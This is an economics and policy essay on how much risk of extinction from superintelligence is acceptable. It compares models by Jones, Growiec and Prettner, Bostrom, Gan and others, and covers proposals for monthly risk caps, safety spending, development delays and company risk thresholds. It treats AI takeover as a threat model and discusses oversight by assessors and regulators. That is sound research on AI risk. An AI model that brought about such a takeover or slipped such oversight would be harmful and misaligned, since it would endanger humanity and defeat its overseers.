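Even with logarithmic utility, the case for accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction is weaker than it looks. Using AI for 40 years raises expected utility from 6 to 6.7. Stopping after 20 years raises it to 6.55, with an 18% chance of extinction. The second 20 years nearly double the risk for about a fifth of the total gain.

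According to the model, poorer people should accept more risk. With η = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a w of 2.5 and would tolerate a hazard of up to 4% a year. AI entrepreneurs may also tolerate more risk than the average person, Jones says in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

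### What longer lives add

Jones's other model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows faster and perhaps fewer people die. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is

1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI)

With η = 2, utility each year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Jones discounts each future year by 2%, half of it for deaths and half for time preference after allowing for births. Seven units of utility a year for ever are then worth 7 / 0.02, or 350. The 1/c term shrinks as people grow richer. Its discounted total is 1 / (0.02 + 0.02), or 25, with 2% growth (no AI), and 1 / (0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, with 10% growth (AI). The future is therefore worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and the cut-off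 risk is 1 − 325 / 341.7, or 4.9%.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Growth matters little unless utility is close to logarithmic. At η = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite income raises the cut-off by about two percentage points, while halving mortality raises it by 24. If AI halved mortality but didn't affect growth, the cut-off would still be about 26%. Mortality matters more because longer lives add years worth 6 or 7 units of utility each, whereas extra income only brings the utility of each year closer to its ceiling.

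Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the extinction risk worth accepting. When Jones lowers the yearly discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the cut-off for infinite riches (with η = 2) falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more value. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%. Mortality is part of the discount rate, so halving it lowers the rate from 0.55% to 0.05% and makes the future 11 times as valuable.

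The 91% figure is suspect because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the model counts all the additional people. He argues that this growth isn't essential and gives another example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, in which doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%. That is still an enormous risk, but the drop from 91% suggests that much of the higher figure came from population growth.

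### A stricter answer from similar ingredients

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, revised April 2026) uses the same kind of utility function and reaches much lower limits. It compares 1.75% growth without an AI takeover with growth of up to 40% after one. In the paper's preferred case, where AI raises growth to 30%, η is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 0.28%. This limit is 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with η = 2.

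They also consider disasters that come later, for example because an AI that starts out with good goals cannot correct them when circumstances change. In the preferred case, people should accept an AI that is certain to cause extinction only if the extinction is at least 196 years away. If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption and nobody reduces it, people should never accept the AI.

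Jones would call a 5% risk acceptable in some cases where Growiec and Prettner would reject a 0.01% risk, mainly because they value being alive differently. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, in line with what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at subsistence, the lowest consumption at which a person survives. Their cut-offs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, as if someone living on $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year.

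With η = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or $17 million at Jones's consumption figure. If a year of life is instead worth six times a year's consumption and everything else stays the same, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore a poor guide for policy, although a reader who thinks the usual value of a statistical life is far too low for judging extinction risk may still prefer it.

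Growiec and Prettner leave out AI's effect on ordinary mortality. They accept that cures would favour the gamble, but they compare the risk from AI with other extinction risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, which they consider much smaller. Jones compares the risk from AI with deaths from all causes, including heart disease and cancer. His planner considers a 10% chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, though Jones concedes that many would disagree. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner give one reason to disagree: people can partly make up for individual deaths by having children, which is impossible after extinction.

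### A test of life expectancy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also counts ordinary deaths, but only among people alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might cure ageing. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

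Suppose people have an average of 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x < 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

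The highest acceptable risk also varies with age. For a gain of 20 years, a person with ten years left could accept a 67% risk, while one with 60 years left could accept only 25%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore bring the launch forward.

The 97% limit depends heavily on giving the year 3000 as much weight as next year. In Bostrom's formulas, a 3% discount rate lowers the limit to 44%. If life after a launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72%. If people also value each additional life-year a little less than the one before, with the curvature Bostrom takes from health economics, it falls to about 61%.

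### The best launch date

The 97% compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom mostly studies a more realistic choice, in which safety research lowers the risk each year but people die while they wait. Without discounting, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m − n) / (m + r)

where m is the yearly chance of death before a launch (2.5%, to match 40 years of remaining life), n is the chance afterwards (0.07%) and r is the rate at which the risk from AI falls. Suppose that risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would reduce it by 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people would die, and four-fifths of them would otherwise have survived the launch, which is also a loss of about 2 points. Waiting any longer would therefore cost more than it gained.

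| Fall in AI risk per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress on safety favours launching at once, because waiting would reduce the risk very little, while very fast progress means a short wait is enough to finish the safety work.

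These waits are probably too short. A constant 2.5% annual chance of death gives the right average lifespan but the wrong timing, since people mostly die old. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.77% of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of Bostrom's rate. Using 0.77% in the same formula lowers the launch risk in the 10% row from 19% to about 6%, and lengthens the wait from a starting risk of 20% from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait would be a little shorter, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

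Discounting can delay or hasten the launch. The table below keeps Bostrom's 2.5%, with an assumed risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life equally good after launch | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate, life equally good | 11.3 years | 15% |
| No discounting, life twice as good | 9.2 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
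| The same, with diminishing value of life-years | About 8.4 years | 21% |

If AI's only benefit is a longer life, most of that benefit comes decades from now, after people would otherwise have died. Discounting shrinks it but barely reduces the loss from dying soon, which favors waiting for more safety. If AI also makes life twice as good, part of the benefit starts as soon as the AI is launched, and an impatient person doesn't want to postpone it.

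Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, waiting would still be best in this example until the risk fell to 34%, because a failed launch would mean losing that life. The case for waiting is stronger if each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, because the last few centuries of a 1,400-year life then add less to the benefit of a successful launch.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to examine, and later slows as they run out of easier problems. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and hold it back for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests can shorten or lengthen the pause if whoever controls the launch acts on the results. Progress in ordinary medicine would also reduce the deaths caused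 by waiting. If age-related decline were going to slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years does now.

### Who counts and who decides

Bostrom's 97% is the risk above which a launch no longer raises average life expectancy. That doesn't mean anyone should accept a 97% risk, and he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. The average also doesn't show how the gains are distributed. In a footnote, he allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. A launch certain to kill 97% of people would then still raise average life expectancy if the other 3% each lived another 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch. Few people would accept his comparison to risky surgery in that case.

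Leaving out future people changes the result even more. The biosecurity estimate discussed earlier put the future at 10^16 life-years. If those years count in full and AI would not change their number, the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 0.1%. Bostrom's own 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. He left future generations out of the 97% calculation, to be covered in later work, and has told critics that the person-affecting view is not his whole position. He still thinks it is useful to work out what each moral view implies, and points out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future.

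People alive now may also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers love for children and grandchildren, but argues that it roughly cancels out because the young also love their parents and grandparents, who need an earlier launch. This argument doesn't apply to the wish for humanity itself to continue, which Bostrom thinks belongs in the separate analysis of future generations. But that wish is a preference of existing people, so it should count in his own framework.

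The effect of caring about humanity's survival depends on the other assumptions. If someone cares about it as much as about the rest of their own life, the highest risk they would accept falls only from 97% to 94% without discounting, because a 1,400-year life outweighs almost everything else. With a 3% discount rate, it falls from 44% to 28%.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the person-affecting framing "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion after publishing the argument for it. He also thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and Bostrom warns that people may misunderstand their own interests. But Häggström calls it paternalism to launch on that basis, overriding what people say they want in a matter that could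 kill them.

Häggström's strongest objection concerns consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could refuse a launch of superintelligence. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper acknowledges that the young and the old have different interests but does not discuss consent. Majority support would be much weaker than a patient's consent, because it would still leave billions of people exposed against their will, but it is far more than any company has sought. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders or company heads will make the decision, and that their careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk.

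### When standing still is dangerous too

In Jones's model, as in Growiec and Prettner's, a future without AI has no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) drop that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress may bring protective technologies sooner, and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. The growth rate that minimises total risk is therefore usually above zero.

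Suppose existing weapons carry a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction and a technology that would remove the danger is 50 years away, for a total risk of 9.5%. If AI halved the wait to 25 years, that risk would fall to 4.9%, so humanity would be more likely to survive with the AI as long as the AI's own one-off risk of extinction was below about 4.9%. This calculation compares only chances of extinction, so it doesn't require putting a value on growth or lives.

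The argument is less informative about the danger from AI itself. In their 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner allowed that acceleration could raise risk if policy failed badly enough or if the acceleration itself were dangerous. The 2025 paper adds that if the danger comes from a single transition, reaching it sooner leaves the total risk unchanged (quoted in the newsletter 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). Speed must therefore help by shortening exposure to other dangers. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, which he thinks humanity would very probably survive. Together that is roughly 0.03% a year, so escaping both dangers sooner could offset only a small risk from AI.

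### Which assumptions move the answer most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how little the limits depend on forecasts of economic growth:

| Model | Change | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | η from 1.01 to 2 | 35% → 4.9% |
| Jones, η = 2 | Infinite consumption instead of 10% growth | 4.9% → 7.1% |
| Jones, η = 2 | Mortality halved | 4.9% → 29% |
| Jones, η = 2 | Mortality cut to Bostrom's 0.07% | 4.9% → about 50% |
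| Growiec and Prettner, η = 1.5 | Year of life worth 6 times consumption, not 430 | 0.28% → about 16% |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life after success, not 1,400 | 97% → 33% |
| Bostrom | 3% discount rate | 97% → 44% |
| Bostrom | 10^16 future life-years included | 97% → about 0.1% |

Someone who expects AI mainly to raise incomes should accept at most a few per cent risk of extinction, unless they think utility is close to logarithmic. Otherwise, a limit of 10% or more is justified only if AI would extend lives considerably and ordinary deaths count on the same scale as extinction. People who reject that equivalence, or who give full weight to future generations, arrive at a limit well below 1% from the same medical forecast. Better evidence about AI and medicine could settle only part of this disagreement.

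All three models also assign the worst outcome a utility of zero, the same as death, so they leave out futures in which people survive an AI takeover but live in misery. Including those futures would lower every limit on acceptable risk.

These limits apply to the full benefits of superintelligence, whereas a company usually decides about one model that might bring those benefits slightly closer. At current death rates, reaching Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans one month earlier would save about 0.06% of the people now alive. If that were a release's only benefit, and only existing people counted, the release could justifiably add at most a 1-in-1,700 chance of extinction, compared with the 97% limit for superintelligence as a whole.

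## How much spending or delay is lower AI risk worth?

Jones's earlier models treat the danger from AI as a gamble at fixed odds, which people can only accept or refuse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that this is wrong because developers' choices change the odds. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has an interest in this view, but the point is fair. If money or time can lower the risk, a decision-maker also has to know how much of either to give up.

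Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed anyway. He draws a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

### Jones's three factors

People should keep spending on safety until the enjoyment they lose with the last dollar equals the value of the protection it buys. Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three factors:

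s / (1 − s) = E × p × V

Here s is the share of output spent on reducing the risk, and p is the chance of extinction. E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year, V is about 180.

Jones then picks values he considers low, an E of 0.01 and a p of 1%. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so he concludes that a country should spend at least 1.8% of its output. An E of 0.01 does sound modest, since if it stayed constant, a hundredfold increase in spending would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.955%.

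The fuller model in his January 2025 draft, which he marked as preliminary, makes E depend on how much people have already spent. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Future generations are given no weight. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Halving the risk to 0.5% lowers the figure to 8.3%, and counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%.

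Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions:

| Assumptions | Average share of output to spend | Simulations in which spending nothing is best | Simulations in which at least 1% is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0% and 2%, only people alive now count | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Same risk, one future generation counts too | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk between 0% and 10%, only people alive now count | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

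Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. The baseline's optimal spending falls to zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

### A problem with the draft's arithmetic

The baseline result is inconsistent with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption. Only half of the 1% risk can be removed, and this spending removes about two-thirds of that half, or 0.33 percentage points. At 180 years of consumption per life, that reduction is worth 0.6 years of consumption, well under half the cost.

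The cause seems to be that the formula counts the protection from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including the other nine years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's 15.8% is then the right answer for a 10% risk, and his 8.3% for a 5% risk. At a 1% risk, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and most of the simulations in the first row of the table would also give an optimum of zero. The rough lower bound falls from 1.8% of output a year to 0.18%, which is still about $55 billion a year for the United States.

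This correction weakens the claim that even a 1% risk justifies enormous budgets, but the case remains strong for people who accept the medians of 5% and 10% from the survey of AI researchers.

The answer also depends on E, whose value Jones assumes without evidence. Shulman and Thornley judged that a $400 billion package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same money cuts the risk by about 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth as much. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, but at its level of effectiveness the first dollar would return about $9 instead of 42 cents. On Jones's curve, the first billion dollars is also hardly more useful than the hundredth billion. Safety work probably includes some cheap and very useful projects, which could be worth funding at a 1% risk even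 if a programme costing 15.8% of output is not.

### A cap of 1% a month

A society can also accept delay to lower AI risk. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, sets out four ways for the US government to slow the leading companies. The first three are a pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, and a rule that companies may do AI research only with models at least a certain number of months old. The fourth is a limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and a company would have to stay below, for example, 1% existential risk per month.

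The group derives the 1% from an illustrative example. In it, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. Regulation could cut that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one causes a takeover is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The 75% figure corresponds to a risk of about 2.5% per company per month.

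A monthly cap doesn't set the total risk, though. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, which leaves room for 12 months of delay. If the companies used all 12 months and took the maximum risk allowed each month, the total risk over 30 months would be about 60%. Keeping it to 40% would require a cap of about 0.57% a month.

The authors say their threshold is "enormously high" in one sense, and compare it with the aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure. Spread over the 730 hours in a month, 1% is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit. The failure here is also far worse, since it is the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

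Aviation regulators started from an accident rate they wanted to improve on, whereas the 1% comes from a guess about how much safety one country can buy before a rival overtakes it. It therefore doesn't imply that a 40% risk is acceptable, and nearly every limit Jones derives from the benefits of faster growth is below 40%. The cap resembles Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, with the lead over China determining what is practicable, but it sets no level of risk at which the activity must stop.

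The approach also needs assessors who can put a number on the risk. The group concedes that companies would press them for low estimates, and that the existing outside review of AI companies gives no probabilities. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that by December 2026 the group was arguing against relying on this approach for now, and preferred limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

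### What delay buys

Slower AI development isn't necessarily safer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given ability and builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model and doesn't depend on how long the company takes to get there.

Suppose a company's current model carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each month, and training the next one carries a one-off risk of 5%. If the next model is ten months away, the total risk is about 10%. Delaying it by another ten months raises the total to about 15%. The delay is worthwhile only if safety researchers use the extra time to cut that total by more than a third.

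Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, therefore treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown, and notes that nobody has measured it in terms of risk removed. He asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline, meaning that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late. His example uses the AI Futures Project's figures, with a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total. The argument goes as follows:

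1. With no safety research, operating the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, which makes disaster within a month 94% likely. That is 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard almost six times.
3. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months.
4. The full-speed schedule of 18 months plus a year of delay allows 30 months. Both promises are therefore impossible if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed.

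A regulator who cannot rule out research that is half as productive as assumed therefore cannot make both promises, whatever rule it writes.

The 57% is a minimum, because companies also need computing power to develop the models. Gan proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay" that comes close to this minimum. Companies spend a year only on safety research, then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. This works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed.

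| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Value of AI services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% |
| The same | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest version that meets both promises, with 7.5 months of safety research first | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

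The second policy is harsher than a 13% loss sounds, because customers get nothing for 30 months. The loss is only 13% because services grow so quickly that most of the five-year value comes at the end.

These results depend on guesses. Gan sets the productivity of research so that a 12-month pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, in line with the AI Futures Project's judgement, so the table is not evidence for that judgement. Gan also assumes that lessons from today's models carry over fully to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, learn-then-replay needs research to be more productive than he assumes. If research achieves nothing, slowing down raises the chance of catastrophe because people are exposed to dangerous models for longer. Fixed minimum shares for customers and safety research raise it by 5.4 percentage points, and making companies do research with older models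 raises it by 16.8 points.

Gan reports lost services and catastrophe risk separately, so readers can apply their own weight. With Gan's numbers, almost any weight favors the harshest policy over full speed. That policy cuts the risk by 67 percentage points and gives up 13% of five years of AI services, so it is worthwhile unless avoiding a catastrophe is worth less than a fifth of those services. The weight matters more if the danger is smaller. If the full-speed risk were 5%, the same policy would cut it to about 0.3%, and would be worthwhile only if avoiding a catastrophe were worth nearly three times the five-year value of AI services. Most people would still accept the policy, but at a full-speed risk of 0.1% the required multiple is about 140, and the choice is no longer obvious.

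### Who gives up the computing power

Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a related choice, in which a company that wants more computing power for safety can take it from its customers or from the research that makes its models stronger. Only taking it from research slows development, which gives safety work more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

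Whether customers lose less when computing power is taken from research or from their own use depends on how much they could use once development is complete. If they could then use most of what research had been using, they lose a great deal with every month of delay and are better off giving some up now. In Gan's baseline, the dividing line is 63.5% of all computing power. If customers end up with less than that, they lose less when it is taken from research. In one leading company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that at such a high share, customers lose less when it is taken from research, even if they could later use everything research frees.

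Taking computing power only from customers achieves less than learn-then-replay does. If customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during the 18 months, and most of the safety work happens early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

A regulator usually knows less than the company it regulates, and the company may gain more from success, or suffer less from failure, than everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask which rule works best under these conditions. In their model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is risky because it is irreversible, and waiting postpones the gains.

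One proposed answer is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may expand in each period and changes as the regulator learns. For example, a regulator could let a company double the computing power behind its models this year, then allow another doubling next year if tests go well and none if they go badly. The company may always go slower. It might do so because it has seen a warning sign that the regulator hasn't, and holding back would keep open the option of stopping. A tax could also slow the company down, but to set it well the regulator would need to know what the company believes and wants.

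Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives the best worst-case result across all the ways a company might learn and all the skewed incentives their model allows. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, it is also the only such rule the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

The proof doesn't determine the speed limit. To set it, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, which requires a value for success, a value for harm and a probability for each. Every speed limit of this kind therefore depends on a tradeoff weight. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has expanded, which is easier for products on sale than for models that a company uses only internally.

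### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted the delay of at least six weeks so it could protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to projects such as alignment.

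Amodei called the six-week pretraining pause "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research at Anthropic continues in the meantime. He thinks the model behind that figure gives a slightly low estimate. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't determine.

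Another of Anthropic's measures may have more effect. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on stronger ones. Lifland expects that keeping up this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60 days Amodei wants as a legal minimum would postpone it by about four months. The delays add up because the wait repeats with every new model, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer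 to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small and that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than America's lead over China allows, so he would pause AI research and seek an international agreement.

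A short delay needs only a small reduction in extinction risk to be worthwhile, even on assumptions that favour speed. Suppose superintelligence would end nearly all ordinary deaths, as in Bostrom's model, and the delay postpones that by two and a half days. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 425,000 more people would die, or 1 in 19,000 of those now alive. If only existing people count, the delay is worthwhile as long as the extra work on security and alignment lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 19,000. If the delay instead postponed everything by the full six weeks, the work would have to lower that chance by about 1 in 1,100.

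For a longer delay across the whole industry, the break-even point depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which is the unknown in Gan's analysis. On the same assumptions, each month of delay means the deaths of about 0.06% of people now alive. If a month of research removes 8.3% of the remaining risk, as Gan assumes, waiting another month is worthwhile whenever that risk is above roughly 0.7%, provided the models already in use add little danger in the meantime. If research is a tenth as productive, the risk has to be above about 7%.

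## Thresholds in AI company policies and laws

AI companies and the governments that regulate them have mostly avoided specifying a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Their rules instead rely on criteria that are easier to measure, such as a model's capabilities or the amount of computation used to train it.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called that an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation with a threshold of 10^25 that would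 cover only companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Compute is a convenient filter because a company can forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger and becomes a worse one as developers learn to train equally capable models with less.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or stops a release. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but nobody can yet estimate the harm reliably, whereas companies can test a model's abilities. The researchers therefore recommend that companies first choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and make most decisions by testing for those capabilities.

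### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts guess that 200 people a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help. If the model raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 2 million, the added risk is 200 divided by 2 million, or 1 in 10,000, which is the regulator's limit. The capability threshold belongs at that level of help, because a model that helped attackers more would need safeguards. If a later model raised each person's chance by 1 in 1,000, it would add a risk of nearly 20% a year without safeguards. To meet the limit, its safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 2,000 attempts.

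No experiment can detect a 1-in-2-million change in someone's chance of success, so the company needs to measure a proxy, such as whether novices who use the model can complete certain laboratory steps.

Koessler and colleagues list four objections to risk thresholds, including that AI risk estimates are very unreliable. An error in the estimate makes the safeguards too strict or too lax. If 2,000 people would attempt the attack instead of 200, the safeguards can let through only 1 attempt in 20,000. They recommend that risk estimates inform the choice of capability thresholds without dictating it, and gain influence if they become more reliable. This is sensible, but a company that may overrule an estimate can do so whenever the estimate is inconvenient, which removes part of the appeal of a fixed number.

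AI is also a general-purpose technology, so a model that is good at virology can help a terrorist or a vaccine laboratory. A limit based only on harm would ignore the value of the vaccines. Koessler and colleagues propose that whoever sets the limit also weigh the benefits, the cost of safeguards, and the uncertainty about all of these.

A numerical limit on risk gives companies a reason to underestimate it. A company can also skew a capability test by making a half-hearted effort to draw out a dangerous ability, but an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test. Outsiders have no similar way to check a company's guess about how many people want to commit mass murder.

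The remaining objection is that choosing the number involves moral judgements that many people will dispute, but companies make the same judgements when they don't choose one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company without a stated tolerance still defines acceptable risk through the safeguards it picks, and that outsiders then find the tolerance harder to examine.

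### What companies say they will accept

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks when Stelling and colleagues, who work with the non-profit SaferAI, scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on stating a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes risk tolerance.

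The scores measure which commitments a document contains, not whether the company keeps them. SaferAI also graded against a template that one of its researchers helped write, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement about what a framework is for. But documents companies have published since then support the finding on risk tolerance.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic describes its aim as making sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", and promises regular reports explaining whether it thinks the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The policy outlines a cost-benefit analysis but gives no probability, no value for a death and no method for comparing the two sides. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that users will not become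 "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", but it doesn't define "significantly".

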